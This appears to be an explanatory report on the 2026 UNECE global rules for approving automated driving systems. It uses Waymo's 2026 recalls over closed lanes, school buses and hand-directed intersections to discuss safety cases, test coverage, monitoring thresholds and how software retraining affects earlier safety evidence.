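A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable safety risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The main duties are:

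- *Safety management.* Auditors examine how the company manages safety throughout the system's life.
- *A safety case.* The company argues, with evidence, that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.
- *Tests.* The company tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads.
- *Credible simulation.* The company has to show that its virtual tests are good enough to support the claims it bases on them.
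- *Monitoring and reporting.* The company tracks how the system performs after release, and every vehicle carries a data recorder.

These duties apply to the driving system as a whole, whether engineers programmed its parts or trained them. The drafters also discussed AI separately. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a paper from the GTR negotiations that clarifies a statement on the use of AI. A company could include an ISO/PAS 8800 argument about its sign detector in the safety case, but it would still have to show what the car does with the detector's output.

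Whether a simulator is credible depends on what it is used to show. Engineers can check simulated braking by comparing stopping distances with those on a track. But a simulator that gets braking right may still draw traffic cones that a neural network responds to differently from real ones, so engineers need a separate comparison for perception. Even perfectly drawn cones are little help if nobody has modelled the odd ways road crews sometimes arrange them.

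The drafters are also writing guidance, which explains the rules without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposals for it from April and May. When assessors run their own tests to confirm the company's claims, they may choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the *operational design domain* (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. If the system is involved in a collision during testing, the company has to find the root cause and, if the system helped to cause it, show before approval that the problem has been dealt with.

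Under one proposal, assessors can judge whether the tests cover enough by looking at the operating environment, the skills the system needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. These measures are very different from counting which branches of a program the tests run. According to a footnote, none of them is robust alone.

### Arguments instead of pass marks

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the record of that meeting. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global technical regulation (GTR) sets no single performance limit.

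One reason for this choice is that a system for motorway traffic jams and a city robotaxi need different skills, so a test that suits one may be meaningless for the other. Networks also change with each release. A pass on a fixed test applies only to the version tested, while an audit of how the company tests its releases is relevant to later versions too. A manufacturer that knows the test can also train its network to pass it. If every car has to brake for a dummy child stepping out from behind a white van, a network may learn to do that and still miss a child between two lorries.

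Fixed tests are also bad at finding rare failures. If a car wrongly enters one in every 1,000 closed lanes it encounters, twenty track tests with cones would have about a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem.

The objection to this approach is that the manufacturer writes the safety argument and chooses its claims and most of its evidence. An argument can be persuasive but wrong if it depends on an assumption that nobody noticed. For example, "the car detects 99.9 percent of cones, so it will stay out of closed lanes" assumes that the car never drives between cones it has detected. An assessor needs skill to spot such an assumption, and access to the company's data to find out how much it matters.

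Under the 1958 agreement, an approval authority's competence also matters in other countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirement for approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore look for the least demanding competent authority, and the other countries would depend on that authority's judgement.

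Without fixed numbers, manufacturers can also disagree about how much testing is enough. One might test 20 scenarios and another 2,000, and both could call that sufficient. The European Commission proposed guidance on how much to test people's responses when the car asks them to take over. The proposal removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, and encouraged manufacturers to explain which scenarios they test and justify the number.

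A few compulsory tests would be a useful minimum because they would catch gross failures and their results are hard to dispute, but they can't replace the safety case. For failures as rare as one in 1,000 closures, neither may be enough, and the first convincing evidence may come from cars already on the road.

### Thirteen cars in construction zones

Waymo's cars provided such evidence in April and May 2026. Waymo described the events in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered construction zones planned in advance. Near San Francisco, they drove between cones that closed off a lane. The later events in the table come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims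 Journal, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five cars do so in Phoenix |
| 20 April | A Waymo safety committee starts to review the events and restricts freeway driving until it has put countermeasures in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes near San Francisco |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
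| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 9 November | Another three |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, without a finished remedy |

The June recall covered 3,871 driving systems, which were all the fifth-generation systems able to drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo reported that 100 percent of them had the defect, as expected with a systematic fault.

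The 13 events happened on only three days, 12 of them on two of those days. Different cars probably made the same mistake at the same few closures, so a fleet's miles aren't independent tests.

Waymo didn't state in its filing who first noticed the events, but passengers noticed at least one. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of the cars near San Francisco, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). A car that fails to recognise a closed lane can't report that it has entered one, so someone else, such as a passenger, the police or a road worker, has to notice, or the company has to compare the car's route with a list of planned closures.

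Waymo's remedy included this kind of outside information. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let its remote staff help more when a car had entered one.

Monitoring under the UN rules will depend on which events companies have to report. Two industry groups say, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that some reporting thresholds depend on whether the vehicle's event data recorder was triggered. These recorders are mainly meant for crashes. Waymo said none of the 11 closed-lane events behind its November recall involved a collision, so a threshold based only on crashes would have missed them all.

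### What happened after the update

In November, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the entire fleet. The cars are staying off freeways while Waymo works on a remedy.

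The June update was not enough, although Waymo had considered it good enough to resume freeway driving. It may still have had some effect. There were 13 events on three days before the update and 11 over 40 days after it, but these counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. Waymo attributes the later events to unusual circumstances, which may differ from those in spring.

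The DMV and Waymo also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt, while the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. One proposal for the UN guidance would have companies judge performance problems by their frequency and severity. That test could support either side, because none of the 11 events caused an injury, but a car at freeway speed could seriously injure a road crew.

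The comparison with a competent human driver is just as open to interpretation. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A company's cars could meet the criterion on average because they never drink or fall asleep, and still be worse than most people at recognising a closed lane. Road workers bear the risk of that weakness, though most of the benefit goes to other people.

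On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another over intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. This recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

A third remedy is also in doubt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded away its stop arm. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether Waymo's update had solved the problem. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

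### Could anyone have written the requirement beforehand?

The requirement not to enter a closed lane is easy to write for the car as a whole. It would also have been easy to identify, for instance with STPA, because the command "change to the right lane" is obviously dangerous when that lane is closed.

The rule becomes difficult when engineers break it down into requirements for components. They might require the detector to find 99 percent of cones within 100 metres, but a sign on the ramp, an arrow board or a row of police cars driving slowly side by side can also close a lane. This is the grounding problem again, because "closed" is no easier to specify completely than "pedestrian".

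Perfect detection would not have been enough either. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars in the spring events had given too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that gave too much weight to other dangers may have recognised the cones and driven between them anyway. Waymo did not say in the filing whether engineers wrote those priorities or the system learned them. A simple order of priority that always put staying out of closed lanes first would not be safe, because entering an empty one may be the best choice when a lorry is about to hit the car from behind.

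An earlier recall shows the difference between detection and decision more clearly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping. The cars would still have met any requirement that covered only flood detection.

The failures at school buses and hand-directed intersections are easier to state in advance. In both cases, a car that has been told to stop should stay where it is until it gets a signal to go. In temporal logic, with U for "until", the rule is

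G(*stop signal* ⟹ (*stationary* U *signal to go*)).

The car should not treat losing sight of the officer as a signal to go, just as software should not treat a missing message from the pedal sensor as a sign that the driver has released the pedal. A programmer could write this rule as a few lines of ordinary code around the network. It needs an exception for an officer who has left, perhaps a call to remote staff after a minute. The rule still depends on the network to recognise the officer's signals to stop and to go, but it would keep the car from moving off when something briefly blocks its view of the officer.

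Under the UN's draft guidance, an automated system must have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from "road safety agents" such as the police. The manufacturer may rely on remote staff or let the agent drive the car. GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists lights, sirens, audio messages and written signs as examples of how agents give instructions, but doesn't mention hand signals.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

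In countries with *type approval*, a manufacturer can't sell a model until an authority has approved it. European Union law requires approval authorities or their technical services to assess automated driving systems against technical specifications. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA can test vehicles after they go on sale, investigate defects and order recalls.

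In the US, a car that violates no federal standard can still be recalled if it has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, a test close to the UN criterion. NHTSA's recall form has a space for any standard the vehicle violates, and Waymo left it blank in June. The federal standards cover matters such as brakes and lights, not whether a car recognises a closed lane. The US and UN systems differ mainly in when somebody outside the company examines the evidence.

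Type approval would have let an outside assessor ask about construction zones before the first passenger got in, though the assessor might not have asked about cars driving between cones. Approval can also delay a repair if the authority has to examine the new software first, whereas Waymo updated its fleet within three weeks of deciding on the June recall. But an authority examining the update might have found that it wasn't enough.

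American companies still need prior approval in some states, which require permits for driverless operation. California's DMV used its authority over driverless operation to take Waymo's cars off the freeways before Waymo filed the second recall.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

An approval and a safety case each apply to a particular version of the software. When engineers change one function of a conventional program, they can compare the old and new code line by line and trace which other functions depend on it. Retraining a neural network may change every weight, and comparing the old and new weights does not show which situations the network will handle differently.

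| Evidence | After a change to one function | After retraining a network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Still apply unless the intended behaviour changed | Same |
| Reviews | Repeat for the changed lines and whatever depends on them | Review the new data and training settings, since nobody can read the weights |
| Test results | Repeat tests of the function and its users, plus tests of the whole program | Repeat all of them |
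| Proofs | Keep those for modules whose code and contracts are unchanged | Repeat all of them |
| Record on the road | Relevant if the change is small and well isolated | Belongs to the old network |

The distinction between the columns isn't absolute. A small change in code can affect distant functions by using more memory or processor time, which is why testers also rerun tests of the whole program. Retraining a network doesn't change the conventional checkers around it, so the evidence about them still holds.

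A retrained network can fail less often overall and still fail in scenes it used to handle correctly, so the team has to compare the old and new versions scene by scene. Suppose the old network fails in 200 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails in 150. If the old network handled 60 of those 150 scenes correctly, the update has removed 110 failures and introduced 60. The car may have become more dangerous if those 60 include most of the scenes with road workers.

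Evidence from the road takes longer to replace. By the 3/*p* rule, a fleet has to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show that it enters fewer than one in 1,000. If the fleet encounters 1,000 a month and the company retrains the network every month, each version encounters only about 1,000 closures, which is too few to show this.

The company can quickly run the new version on recordings from earlier drives, but the recordings don't change in response to what it does. If the new network brakes earlier than the old one did, the other cars in the recording carry on as before, and the camera images no longer match the car's position. To see what would have happened next, engineers need a simulator and evidence that the simulation is credible.

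Audited safety management is meant to fill some of this gap, because the company's process stays in place when the network changes. But it is indirect evidence, since a company can review every incident promptly, as Waymo's committee did in April and May, and still release an update that solves only part of the problem.

A separate UN regulation has covered software updates to vehicles since 2021, but in May 2026 the drafters of the new automated driving rules listed system updates and the thresholds for them among the practical questions for the next phase. By October, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission had submitted possible amendments on safety management and monitoring, three months before the UN Regulation on automated driving could enter into force.
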